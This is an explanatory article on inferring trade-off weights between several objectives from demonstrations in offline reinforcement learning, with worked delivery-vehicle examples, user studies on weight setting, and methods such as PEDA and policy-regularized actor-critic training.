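# Inferring trade-offs between several objectives from demonstrations in offline reinforcement learning

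## Several objectives, a fixed dataset and no stated weights

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of the theory assumes a single reward, but real tasks usually involve several conflicting aims. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hydroelectric reservoir, whose operators want to generate energy, supply farmers with water and keep the risk of floods low. Another example in the paper is a wind turbine, which wears out sooner when it produces more power.

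Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each such aim, or *objective*, its own reward signal. The agent still needs to know how much each objective counts. People find that hard to write down as numbers, but they can often point to an expert who already gets the balance right, so some methods infer the trade-off from a few recordings of that expert. In many of the same settings, the agent cannot experiment because a bad trial could crash a car or harm a patient. It has to learn from an existing dataset, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*.

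### Vector rewards and weights

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.) A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, obtain the multi-objective version by changing one thing: the reward $\mathbf{r}$ becomes a vector with one entry per objective. The expected discounted return of a policy is then a vector too:

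$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbf{r}_{t+1} \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

With several objectives, a policy's return is a vector, and vectors cannot always be ranked as single numbers can. One policy *dominates* another if it earns at least as much on every objective and strictly more on at least one. If each of two policies is ahead on a different objective, neither dominates, and the returns alone do not determine which is better. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates, so any gain on one objective from a point on the front requires a loss on another.

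A *weight vector* $\mathbf{w}$ settles the comparison. Its entries are non-negative, sum to 1, and state how much each objective counts. Many papers call it a "preference". *Linear scalarization* multiplies each return by its weight and adds up the results, and the number that comes out is the policy's *utility*:

$$u_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

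The second equality holds because a weighted sum distributes over addition. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore apply them to the reward at each step and run an ordinary single-reward algorithm on the result. Nonlinear utilities lack this property. Suppose utility is the smaller of two totals, and an agent earns (0,3) on one step and (3,0) on the next. The totals are (3,3), so the utility is 3, but adding the smaller entry from each step gives 0. Roijers and colleagues use the same two rewards to make this point with a more elaborate function.

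### Three policies

Suppose a delivery vehicle has two objectives, speed and energy saved, and three policies. Policy A drives fast and has returns (10,0), policy B is a compromise with returns (7,6), and policy C drives very slowly and has returns (0,10). None of them dominates another. Let $w$ be the weight on speed and $1-w$ the weight on energy saved.

| Policy | Returns | Utility | At $w=0.2$ | At $w=0.5$ | At $w=0.8$ |
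| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (10,0) | $10w$ | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| B | (7,6) | $7w + 6(1-w) = 6 + w$ | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| C | (0,10) | $10(1-w) = 10 - 10w$ | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Each policy's utility is a straight line in $w$, and the best policy at any weight is the one whose line is highest there. C and B tie when $10 - 10w = 6 + w$, at $w = 4/11$, or about 0.364. B and A tie when $6 + w = 10w$, at $w = 2/3$, or about 0.667. So C is best below 0.364, B between 0.364 and 0.667, and A above 0.667. The lines for A and C cross at 0.5, but B is higher there, so the best policy does not change at that weight.

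A fourth policy, D, has returns (3,8). None of the other three dominates it, but D is never best. Its utility, $8 - 5w$, is below C's for every $w$ under 0.4 and below B's for every $w$ over one third. This happens because D lies below the straight line joining B and C. A policy that follows B in three runs out of seven and C in the other four averages about (3, 8.29), which dominates D. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves more generally that when all objectives share the same transition probabilities and policies may randomize, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weight vector with strictly positive entries. The converse also requires positive entries, since a weight of zero on energy gives (10,0) and (10,5) the same utility even though (10,5) dominates.

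This makes linear weights less restrictive than they look if people care about averages over many runs, but they may not. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each mineral to either of two richer, specialized sites, even though no prices would make the mixed site the most valuable. The owner's utility is nonlinear, so no weight vector describes it.

Researchers also need to score a whole set of policies before the weights are fixed, and they commonly use *hypervolume*. They choose a reference point worse than any returns of interest, draw a rectangle (or a box, with more objectives) between that point and each policy's returns, and measure the region that the rectangles cover together. A larger hypervolume is better. With the reference point (−1,−1), A and C together cover an area of 21, and adding B raises it to 63.

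The choice of reference point affects the result. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends choosing the lower bound in each objective carefully. *MORL-Prompt* (2024), a paper on optimizing text prompts, uses the zero vector. In the vehicle example, A and C would then add nothing to the hypervolume, because each scores zero on one objective and its rectangle has no area. The 2023 paper also describes *expected utility*, an alternative measure that averages the utility of the best available policy over the possible weights. If every $w$ is equally likely, expected utility is 7.5 with A and C alone and about 7.73 with B added. Adding B tripled the hypervolume, so the two measures can differ considerably in how much a policy appears to contribute.

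### Learning from a fixed dataset

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner alternates between acting and learning from the results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline problem as learning without acting. The learner receives a fixed set of transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and must produce the best policy it can from these alone. The data come from a *behaviour policy*, which may be unknown. In medicine, for instance, nobody would let a partly trained program treat patients, but it could learn from treatment histories, where the behaviour policy is how the physicians chose treatments.

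Good behaviour that never occurs in the data may be impossible to discover, so Levine and colleagues assume that the dataset covers enough of it. They concentrate on the problem of *distribution shift*. A better policy has to act differently from the behaviour policy, so the learner relies on its estimates in situations unlike the ones it trained on.

Part of the shift is in the states the learner visits. Suppose a learner copies perfect actions from a dataset and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. One error can lead to an unfamiliar state, where more errors follow. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on the number of errors grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could visit the new states and get correct actions for them, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, $H^2\epsilon$ is 10 and $H\epsilon$ is 0.1.

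The shift in actions does its damage during training. Many algorithms learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, adjusts the estimate for each recorded transition towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The dataset contains $s'$, but it may not contain the action $a'$ that comes out on top. Say the data cover two actions in $s'$, with true values of 5 and 6, and a third action that nobody ever took there has a true value of 2. A neural network has to guess the third value from other cases, and it might guess 9. The maximum then selects the wrong guess, and the target for the previous state inherits it. An underestimate would have done little harm, because the maximum would have passed over it. Taking a maximum therefore turns errors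 in both directions into a bias upwards, as *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) also explains.

An online agent would try the third action, get a poor result and correct the estimate. An offline agent cannot, so the error spreads to earlier states with each round of updates. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment that trained an online algorithm on fixed data from a simulated running robot. The policy's actual return rose, then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that the cause was not ordinary overfitting.

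One remedy keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. In the form that Levine and colleagues give, the learner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $D$ measures how far apart two policies are, and $\epsilon$ is now the permitted distance. A variant subtracts a penalty for distance instead of imposing a limit. If the targets also use actions from this restricted policy, the untried action with the guessed value of 9 mostly drops out, and the learner works with values that the data support. Other methods lower the estimates for poorly supported actions, or, as in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), favour actions with less uncertain values when they compute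 the update.

Such caution can limit performance, because every policy near a mediocre behaviour policy may also be mediocre. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers for a communications network. In the network's logs, 97% of the actions follow a conservative rule and earn a mean reward of 16, while the other 3% are aggressive and average 21. Plain copying earns about 16, and the offline methods earn 17 to 18. Whether these methods should favour the aggressive actions more depends on whether those actions were really good or only artefacts of an old controller, and the logs may not show which.

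The behaviour policies in a multi-objective dataset usually struck different balances between the objectives. If the data mix runs of A and C, and a user wants C's trade-off, then staying close to the data pulls the vehicle partly towards A. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) identified this conflict in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* when they extended the single-reward remedy to several objectives. Coverage is also harder to achieve, because the data have to span trade-offs as well as states and actions. *MODULI* (2024) warns that real datasets tend to be narrow and leave whole regions of weights without examples, and that existing algorithms generalize poorly to those regions.

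### When the weights become known

If someone could state the weights before training, linear scalarization would reduce the task to an ordinary single-objective offline problem. Roijers and colleagues distinguish three situations in which keeping the objectives separate is still useful.

In the first, the weights are unknown until deployment. A public transport operator wants short journeys and low pollution, and can convert both into money, but the price of pollution credits changes daily and replanning the whole network each day may be infeasible. The operator can instead prepare a *coverage set* in advance, which is a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price, and look up the right policy each morning. In the vehicle example, A, B and C form a coverage set under linear utility, so D is not needed.

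In the second situation, which the survey calls decision support, nobody states the weights. A new train line might speed up journeys but spoil a view, and a committee may be unable to agree on what the view is worth. The algorithm prepares a set of policies as before, and people pick one by looking at the outcomes. Their choice implies a trade-off that they never have to express as a formula.

In the third situation, the weights are known from the start. This poses no special difficulty when the utility is linear. Methods that treat the objectives separately are useful here mainly when the utility is nonlinear, because it can then no longer be computed by summing over steps, and the standard algorithms no longer apply.

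Learning a trade-off from demonstrations falls between the cases of the transport operator and the committee. Like the operator's set of policies, the agent has to be ready for any weights. At deployment, it must infer the weights from a sample of the behaviour somebody wants, without a price to set them or a person choosing from a menu of outcomes.

### The problem, stated exactly

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal version. Leaving out the safety costs that they also treat, the first input is the training dataset

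$$\mathcal{D} = \{(s, a, s', \mathbf{r}, \boldsymbol{\omega})\}$$

in which every transition carries a full reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and the weights $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ under which the behaviour policy was acting. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, built a public collection of this kind, D4MORL. It holds 1.8 million annotated runs from six simulated control tasks, with two or three objectives each, and the policies behind the runs pursued randomly sampled weights.

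The second input arrives at deployment. It is a small set of $M$ demonstrations

$$\mathcal{B} = \{(s_i, a_i, s'_i, \mathbf{r}_i)\}_{i=1}^{M}$$

from an expert whose policy is optimal for some *target weights* $\mathbf{w}^*$, the same for every demonstration. These are the weights that describe the trade-off wanted at deployment, and the learner never sees them. The required output is a policy $\pi$ with high utility $\mathbf{w}^* \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. The learner may not try anything in the environment at any stage, including after the demonstrations arrive. Lin and colleagues solve the problem with a method called Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation (PDOA), which fits a probability distribution over the target weights to the demonstrations.

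The dataset includes the reward for every objective at each demonstrated transition, so the learner knows how much speed and how much energy saving the expert obtained at that step. The learner only has to infer the weights, which are a few numbers that sum to 1. For the vehicle, this means inferring the single number $w$. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward function itself is unknown, so the learner would also have to discover that energy matters and how to measure it.

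Success is measured by the utility of the resulting policy, so an error in the estimated weights matters only if it changes that utility. Suppose the target is $w = 0.5$, for which the expert drives like B and gets a utility of 6.5. A learner that estimates 0.6 and picks the best of the three policies for that estimate also chooses B, so it gets the same utility. If it estimates 0.7, it chooses A, which has a utility of 5 under the target weights.

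## Why target weights are hard to set by hand

People mostly find weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how the researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars said they designed their rewards. For all eight, they started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the agent drove well enough. Offline learning doesn't allow such trials, so someone would have to get the weights right without seeing the result.

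### Weights depend on units

Suppose the designers of the delivery vehicle change their unit of energy, so that every energy figure becomes ten times as large. The vehicle behaves exactly as before, but the fast policy A now has returns (10,0), the compromise B has (7,60) and the slow policy C has (0,100). With weight $w$ on speed, the utilities are

$$u_A = 10w, \qquad u_B = 7w + 60(1-w) = 60 - 53w, \qquad u_C = 100 - 100w$$

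C and B tie when $100 - 100w = 60 - 53w$, which gives $w = 40/47$, or about 0.851. B and A tie when $60 - 53w = 10w$, which gives $w = 20/21$, or about 0.952. B was the best policy for weights between 0.364 and 0.667 in the old units, and is now best between 0.851 and 0.952. These ranges do not overlap, so no single weight selects B in both sets of units. Someone who chose 0.5 because speed and energy seemed equally important would have got B before the change but C after it.

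The weights can be converted. If the second objective grows by a factor $k$, the ratio of the first weight to the second must grow by $k$ as well, so $w$ becomes

$$w' = \frac{kw}{kw + 1 - w}$$

For $k = 10$, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.909. But a person who thinks of weights as measures of importance has no reason to expect that changing the units requires changing the weight.

The usual fix is to normalise the objectives, such as by dividing each one by the highest return that any policy achieves on it. This cancels the factor of ten and puts B's range back at 0.364 to 0.667. But the effect of a given weight then depends on which policies are in the dataset. If the dataset contained no runs of C, the highest energy return would be 6 instead of 10. A would have normalised returns of (1,0) and B of (0.7,1), and they would tie at a weight of 0.769 instead of 0.667. A user who asked for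 0.7 would then get B, but would get A if the dataset included C. Even after normalisation, the person setting the weights has to know what range of outcomes each one refers to.

### Behaviour responds unevenly to weights

In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, an agent moves around a grid and ends its run by reaching one of ten treasures. It loses one point per step and gains the value of the treasure, so it has to trade off time against treasure. Each treasure corresponds to one optimal policy. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) lists the range of treasure weights for which each policy is optimal. The last column shows the number of weights in each range, counted in steps of 0.01.

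| Treasure | Optimal for treasure weights | Number of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00–0.05 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.06–0.07 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.09 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.10–0.11 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.12–0.14 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.15–0.16 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.17–0.20 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.21–0.33 | 13 |
| 9 | 0.34–0.50 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.51–1.00 | 50 |

Setting the treasure weight 0.05 too high changes the optimal treasure in 20 of the 21 cases where the correct weight is between 0.00 and 0.20, but in none where it is between 0.51 and 0.95. A user who wants the second treasure has to choose a weight within a range of 0.02, while one who wants the tenth can choose almost any weight above 0.5.

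Some of this unevenness comes from the units. If each step subtracted five points instead of one, the tenth treasure's range would start at about 0.84 instead of about 0.5 under the conversion formula, and the second treasure's range would be roughly three times as wide. A good scale can therefore make weights easier to set, but finding one requires already knowing the optimal policies.

An abrupt change of policy also need not be a costly one. Let $\mathbf{w}^*$ be the target weights and $\mathbf{V}^*$ the returns of the best policy for them, and let $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ be the mistaken weights and $\hat{\mathbf{V}}$ the returns of the best policy for those. Since $\hat{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{V}}$ is at least $\hat{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \mathbf{V}^*$, the lost utility satisfies

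$$\mathbf{w}^* \cdot \mathbf{V}^* - \mathbf{w}^* \cdot \hat{\mathbf{V}} \;\le\; (\mathbf{w}^* - \hat{\mathbf{w}}) \cdot (\mathbf{V}^* - \hat{\mathbf{V}})$$

so a small error in the weights can cost only a little utility when the returns are of moderate size. With the original units, a vehicle owner whose target is 0.65 but who writes 0.70 gets A instead of B. The utility falls only from 6.65 to 6.5, because the two policies are nearly tied at that point. This reassurance holds if the listed objectives cover everything the owner cares about and if training really finds the best policy for the weights it receives. Neither is certain.

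### More objectives, more weight vectors

With weights in steps of 0.1, setting a weight vector means dividing ten tenths among the objectives. For $n$ objectives the number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{n+9}{n-1}$$

which is 11 for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Steps of 0.1 are also coarse. In the treasure task, the 11 vectors select only six of the ten treasures, and the other four are never optimal at any of them. In steps of 0.01, five objectives allow about 4.6 million weight vectors.

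An experienced person can rule out most weight vectors immediately, but setting the weights is still hard. They sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another, and small differences can change the agent's behaviour. Lu and colleagues also use a traffic task with five objectives: steps taken, items collected, traffic rules broken, collisions and bumps into walls. With the weights in that order, (0.01, 0.49, 0.00, 0.49, 0.01) describes an agent that takes a longer path when the traffic is bad, and (0.05, 0.47, 0.00, 0.47, 0.01) describes one that walks on the road to save time. No weight differs by more than 0.04 between the two. The team took its vectors from earlier work, where some weights were negative, and had to tune them by hand to remove the negative weights while keeping the same behaviour.

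### Predicting behaviour from weights

Weights set how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, but the resulting behaviour also depends on which trade-offs are possible in the environment. For example, with weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on energy, the best policy for the vehicle is A, which saves no energy.

Lu and colleagues give the example of a portfolio manager who wants high profits and low risk. The manager may know that profit should count for more, but not whether its weight should be 0.7, 0.8 or something else. The right weight depends on which portfolios are available. If the same portfolio is best at both 0.7 and 0.8, the choice between them makes no difference, just as A is best at both weights in the vehicle example. But the manager would have to solve much of the problem to find out whether that is the case.

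Lin and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with driving styles. Suppose researchers want aggressive, stable and conservative versions of a self-driving policy whose objectives are speed and low energy consumption. They would have to sort driving data into the three styles and estimate weights from how speed and energy use relate in each. Even then, they could not be sure that a policy trained on the "conservative" weights would drive conservatively.

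There may also be no policy that meets all the limits. Suppose the owner of the delivery vehicle demands an energy return of at least 8 and a speed return of at least 5. Some policy easily meets each limit on its own. But the fastest way to average 8 on energy is to use B for half the runs and C for the other half, which gives a speed return of only 3.5. The owner could not have learned this from the objectives alone.

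### How well people do

There is little recent evidence on how well people set weights. The most direct evidence comes from two user studies with 11 participants each, and neither tests exactly the task of choosing a weight vector for competing objectives.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between two ready-made reward functions for an agent that had to avoid hunger in a small grid world with food and water. Participants saw 12 recorded runs ranked from best to worst and had to pick the reward function that fitted the ranking. On average, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. More than half of them (55%) did no better than chance, though three people made no mistakes. When they also saw a score for how well each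 function agreed with the ranking, the average rose to 93%. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners with a master's degree or doctorate set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander by hand. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. The participants watched 15 pairs of clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. After each change of weights, they could check whether the expert's preferred clip in each pair now had the higher return. Six of them also saw an overall agreement score. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights and tested them in 125 runs.

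Four of the five participants without the score ended with weights whose agents never landed on the pad. The fifth participant's agents landed on it 99% of the time. The average landing rate was 20% for this group and 63% for the group with the score. Participants adjusted the weights about 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it.

The individual results also suggest how sensitive behaviour can be to the weights. Two participants, one from each group, settled on the same weights for distance to the pad, leg contact, crashing and safe landing. The first also penalised tilting ten times as heavily as the second and put a small penalty on using the engines, which the second left at zero. The first participant's agents never reached the pad, while the second's reached it every time, although the first set of weights had the higher agreement score (0.68 against 0.62). The study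 does not establish which difference was responsible, and the training algorithm may have played a part.

Some of these failures were sign errors, which cannot occur with a weight vector as defined here because every objective is something to increase and no weight may be negative. Two participants gave distance a positive weight, which rewards flying away from the pad, and a third rewarded crashing. All three had a success rate of zero. The default Lunar Lander weights also differ so much in size that equal weights work badly, though normalisation might partly fix this. The participants never saw an agent trained on their weights, so the study measured how well people predict behaviour from weights without the repeated trials that practitioners normally rely on.

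Some researchers now automate those trials with a language model, which writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises the function based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. Most of the reward functions were again weighted sums, and later rounds mainly retuned the coefficients, with diminishing gains. On tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two people who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. Automation saves labour, but somebody must still judge the behaviour, and each round requires training a new policy and running it in the environment.

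### Browsing policies or choosing demonstrations

People can choose a policy by its outcomes instead of guessing weights. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes how this works in Pinterest's recommender system. The system learns a separate value function for each objective, and a single parameter sets the trade-off without retraining. Engineers try a grid of parameter values, use held-out logs to estimate how each resulting policy would perform, and discard the dominated ones. The people responsible then select a few policies from the remaining Pareto front for live tests. An offline learner could follow the same procedure up to the live tests, but its estimates would be only as good as the logs.

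Browsing works well when there are two objectives to plot and the returns capture enough about each policy. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) show that returns can miss important differences in behaviour. They built a version of the treasure task with treasures on both sides of the map, so neighbouring policies on the Pareto front can send the submarine in opposite directions. This would matter a great deal if one side were another country's waters, but the returns would not reflect it. To find such cases, they record 50 runs of every policy and flag pairs with similar returns and very different behaviour. A person then has to decide whether the difference matters. Inferring weights from demonstrations does not solve this problem either, since a weight vector for time and treasure cannot express a preference for the left side.

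Lin and colleagues argue that picking conservative runs out of a driving dataset can be easier than working out which weights lead to conservative driving. They concede that constructing demonstrations may still take human expertise. Someone has to tell conservative driving from merely slow driving. They also have to find runs that are close to optimal for the intended trade-off, because the method assumes expert demonstrations.

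Neither team compared setting weights with choosing demonstrations in human participants. Lin and colleagues took their demonstrations from simulated datasets. Lu and colleagues generated theirs with trained agents and left real human demonstrations to future work. The user studies suggest that setting weights is hard, but they do not measure how much easier it is to choose good demonstrations.

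## Training one policy that accepts any weights

An offline agent cannot practise in the environment after it has inferred the target weights, so it must already have a policy that can use them. The usual choice is a *weight-conditioned policy*, a single neural network $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$ that takes the weight vector as an input alongside the state. With a weight of 0.2 on speed, the network should drive the delivery vehicle slowly like C, and with 0.8 it should drive fast like A. Inferring weights then means choosing this input. If no weight vector makes the network drive like B, even perfect inference cannot reproduce B's driving.

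Training separate policies for different weights could also work, but the number of policies grows quickly. Zhu and colleagues built D4MORL using existing collections of trained policies, with about 70 for a simulated ant and 2,445 for a hopping robot with three objectives.

### The D4MORL data

The six D4MORL tasks take place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d, a jointed body trades speed against energy saved. Hopper is a one-legged robot whose objectives are running and jumping, and a second version adds energy saved as a third. Ant has four legs and earns separate rewards for moving along two perpendicular axes. For each run, the team drew a weight vector, chose the policy that best matched it, and recorded up to 500 steps. These policies act undisturbed in the *expert* data, but for the *amateur* data the team randomly perturbed their actions with probability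 0.65.

The team left out weights that no behaviour could satisfy. For example, Hopper cannot run without leaving the ground, so no trajectory has all its weight on running. They made some versions of the data with weights spread over the whole remaining range and others with weights concentrated around an even balance, to test how well a policy handles trade-offs that are rare in its training data.

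Each run is labeled with its weights. Few real datasets would have such labels, since drivers, for example, do not record how much weight they gave to speed on each trip. It therefore matters which training methods need them.

### Imitation with weights and returns as inputs

Zhu and colleagues call their own methods Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents (PEDA). These turn the task into supervised learning. The network sees the state, the weights and the *return-to-go*, which is the reward that the recorded run went on to earn from that step onwards:

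$$\mathbf{g}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \mathbf{r}_{t'}$$

The network learns to predict the recorded action by minimising the squared error. The return-to-go lets it distinguish good runs from bad ones, so it can learn from both. At deployment, the user feeds in a high return-to-go, and the network produces the kind of action that led to high returns in the data.

The family's two main members are MODT and MORvS. MODT builds on the Decision Transformer, which treats a run as a sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go and predicts the next action from the last few steps. MORvS is a simpler feed-forward network that uses only the current step and an average return-to-go. The team first tried adding the weights to MODT's sequence as a separate item, but the predicted actions then hardly depended on them. Attaching the weights to every state, action and return-to-go worked better.

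Zhu and colleagues choose which returns to request at deployment by fitting a mapping from weights to returns that are achievable together, based on the data. In the vehicle example, the highest speed and energy returns are both 10, but no policy achieves (10,10) and nothing in the data resembles it. For a weight of 0.5, the mapping would instead give returns close to B's (7,6).

The policies that produced the expert Ant data have a hypervolume of 6.32 million. On that data, MORvS reached 6.41 million with the weights as an input and 5.52 million without them. The version without them still received some information about the weights, because its return-to-go was a weighted sum. Imitation with weights but no returns reached 4.88 million. The benefit of the weight input varied by method and dataset. On the expert Walker2d data, it raised MODT's hypervolume from 0.65 to 4.89 million but MORvS's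 only from 5.10 to 5.14 million. On the amateur Swimmer data, MORvS did slightly better without it.

Imitation of this kind struggles to combine the best parts of different runs. Suppose one run starts well and ends badly, and another does the reverse. Neither start has a high return-to-go, so the data contain no example of how to begin a run that is good throughout. Value learning can join the two good halves if the runs pass through similar states, because it estimates how good each state is from everything that happened after it in any run.

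### Learning a value for each objective

Lin and colleagues combine value learning with a penalty for straying from the data, the standard remedy for distribution shift. Their method trains two networks. The *critic* $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ estimates the return on each objective separately, so its output is a vector. For each recorded transition, it minimises the squared distance between its estimate and the target

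$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s', \mathbf{w})}\left[\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w})\right]$$

The critic takes the weights as an input because the future return depends on how the policy will act from then on. The weighted sum appears only in the loss for the *actor*, the network that chooses actions:

$$L_{\text{actor}}(\mathbf{w}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}(\mathbf{w})}\left[\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w})}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s, a', \mathbf{w})\right] - \kappa\, L_{\text{bc}}(s,a)\right]$$

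Here $\mathcal{D}(\mathbf{w})$ is the part of the dataset that the method uses for the weights $\mathbf{w}$. The *behaviour-cloning* term $L_{\text{bc}}$ grows as the policy's action moves away from the recorded action, and $\kappa$ sets its strength. In the simplest version, $L_{\text{bc}}$ is the squared distance between the two actions.

Suppose the critic's value estimates are (4,1) for accelerating and (2,5) for coasting, and assume for simplicity that they are the same for all weights. With a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on the other objective, the weighted values are 3.4 and 2.6, so the actor learns to accelerate. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, they are 2.2 and 3.8, so it learns to coast. Training repeats this for many sampled weight vectors. A recorded reward vector does not depend on the weights, so one transition can help train the policy for many trade-offs.

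The best value of $\kappa$ is hard to choose. If it is too large, the policy only copies the data, and if it is too small, the policy drifts to actions whose values the critic estimates wrongly. The right balance also differs between weight vectors, because the data cover some trade-offs better than others. Lin and colleagues handle this by treating cloning as an additional objective with its own weight. They train the policy for a range of cloning weights and pick one at deployment by running the policy in the environment. This takes three rounds of ten runs for each weight vector, or about 3,000 runs for the 101 weight vectors they tested. The runs are easy to do in a simulator, but they break the rule that an offline learner may not interact with the environment.

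### When the data pull in different directions

Cloning pulls the policy towards the recorded actions even when these served a different trade-off. Suppose half of the vehicle's runs follow A and set the accelerator to 1.0 on one road, while the other half follow C and set it to 0.2. The setting with the smallest average squared distance from these is 0.6, which no run used. That compromise might be tolerable, but if half the runs steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average action steers straight into it.

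Lin and colleagues measured the damage on the amateur Ant data and the expert Hopper data. They used squared-error cloning to train one policy with all the weight on the first objective and another with all the weight on the second. When trained on the whole dataset, both policies did worse than the behaviour policies and earned very similar returns despite their opposite weights. Returns improved gradually as the team cut each policy's data from 100% to 20%, keeping the runs whose recorded weights were closest to the policy's own. Reducing $\kappa$ did not help, and some of the value estimates diverged, because the cloning term also kept the policy close to actions in the dataset.

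One remedy is therefore to filter the data, but that requires knowing each run's weights. Lin and colleagues assume that nobody recorded them and estimate them from the run's total returns $\mathbf{R}(\tau)$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\tau} = \frac{\mathbf{R}(\tau)}{\lVert \mathbf{R}(\tau) \rVert_1}$$

If the returns are non-negative, this divides each one by their sum. A run then counts as training data for the weights $\mathbf{w}$ if the two vectors point in similar directions:

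$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\tau}}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert\, \lVert \hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\tau} \rVert} \le 2\theta$$

The threshold $\theta$ sets how strict the filter is. At 0 the filter keeps only runs whose estimated weights match exactly, and at 1 it keeps the whole dataset.

Another remedy is to use a *diffusion model* as the policy, because it can represent several separate actions without averaging them. The model learns to predict random noise that has been added to recorded actions. To choose an action, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Depending on the starting noise, it can produce a left turn or a right turn, but rarely something in between. The noise-prediction error serves as the cloning term, while the value term favours the action that suits the given weights. On the two test datasets, diffusion policies did better than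 policies with squared-error cloning, even with all the conflicting runs left in.

### Estimating a run's weights from its returns

The filter's estimate works well for the vehicle in its original units. B's returns of (7,6) give a speed weight of 7/13, or about 0.54, which is within the range where B is the best policy (0.364 to 0.667). A's returns give a weight of 1 and C's give 0, which are also correct.

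It fails if the energy figures become ten times as large. B's returns are then (7,60), and the estimate is 7/67, or about 0.10. But B is the best policy for weights between 0.851 and 0.952 in the new units, so the estimate falls when it should rise.

The filter would then discard the runs the policy should learn from. Suppose the target weight on speed is 0.9 in the new units. B is best for this target, with a utility of 12.3, compared with 9 for A and 10 for C. But the cosine distance between the target weights and the estimated weights is about 0.78 for B and about 0.006 for A, so a strict filter would keep A's runs and discard B's.

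Dividing each return by the highest return on that objective would restore the estimate of 0.54, but that estimate is correct only if the target weights also refer to the rescaled objectives. D4MORL partly avoids the problem through its reward design. In HalfCheetah, for instance, the speed and energy rewards both have a maximum of 5 per step, so neither objective has a much larger scale than the other.

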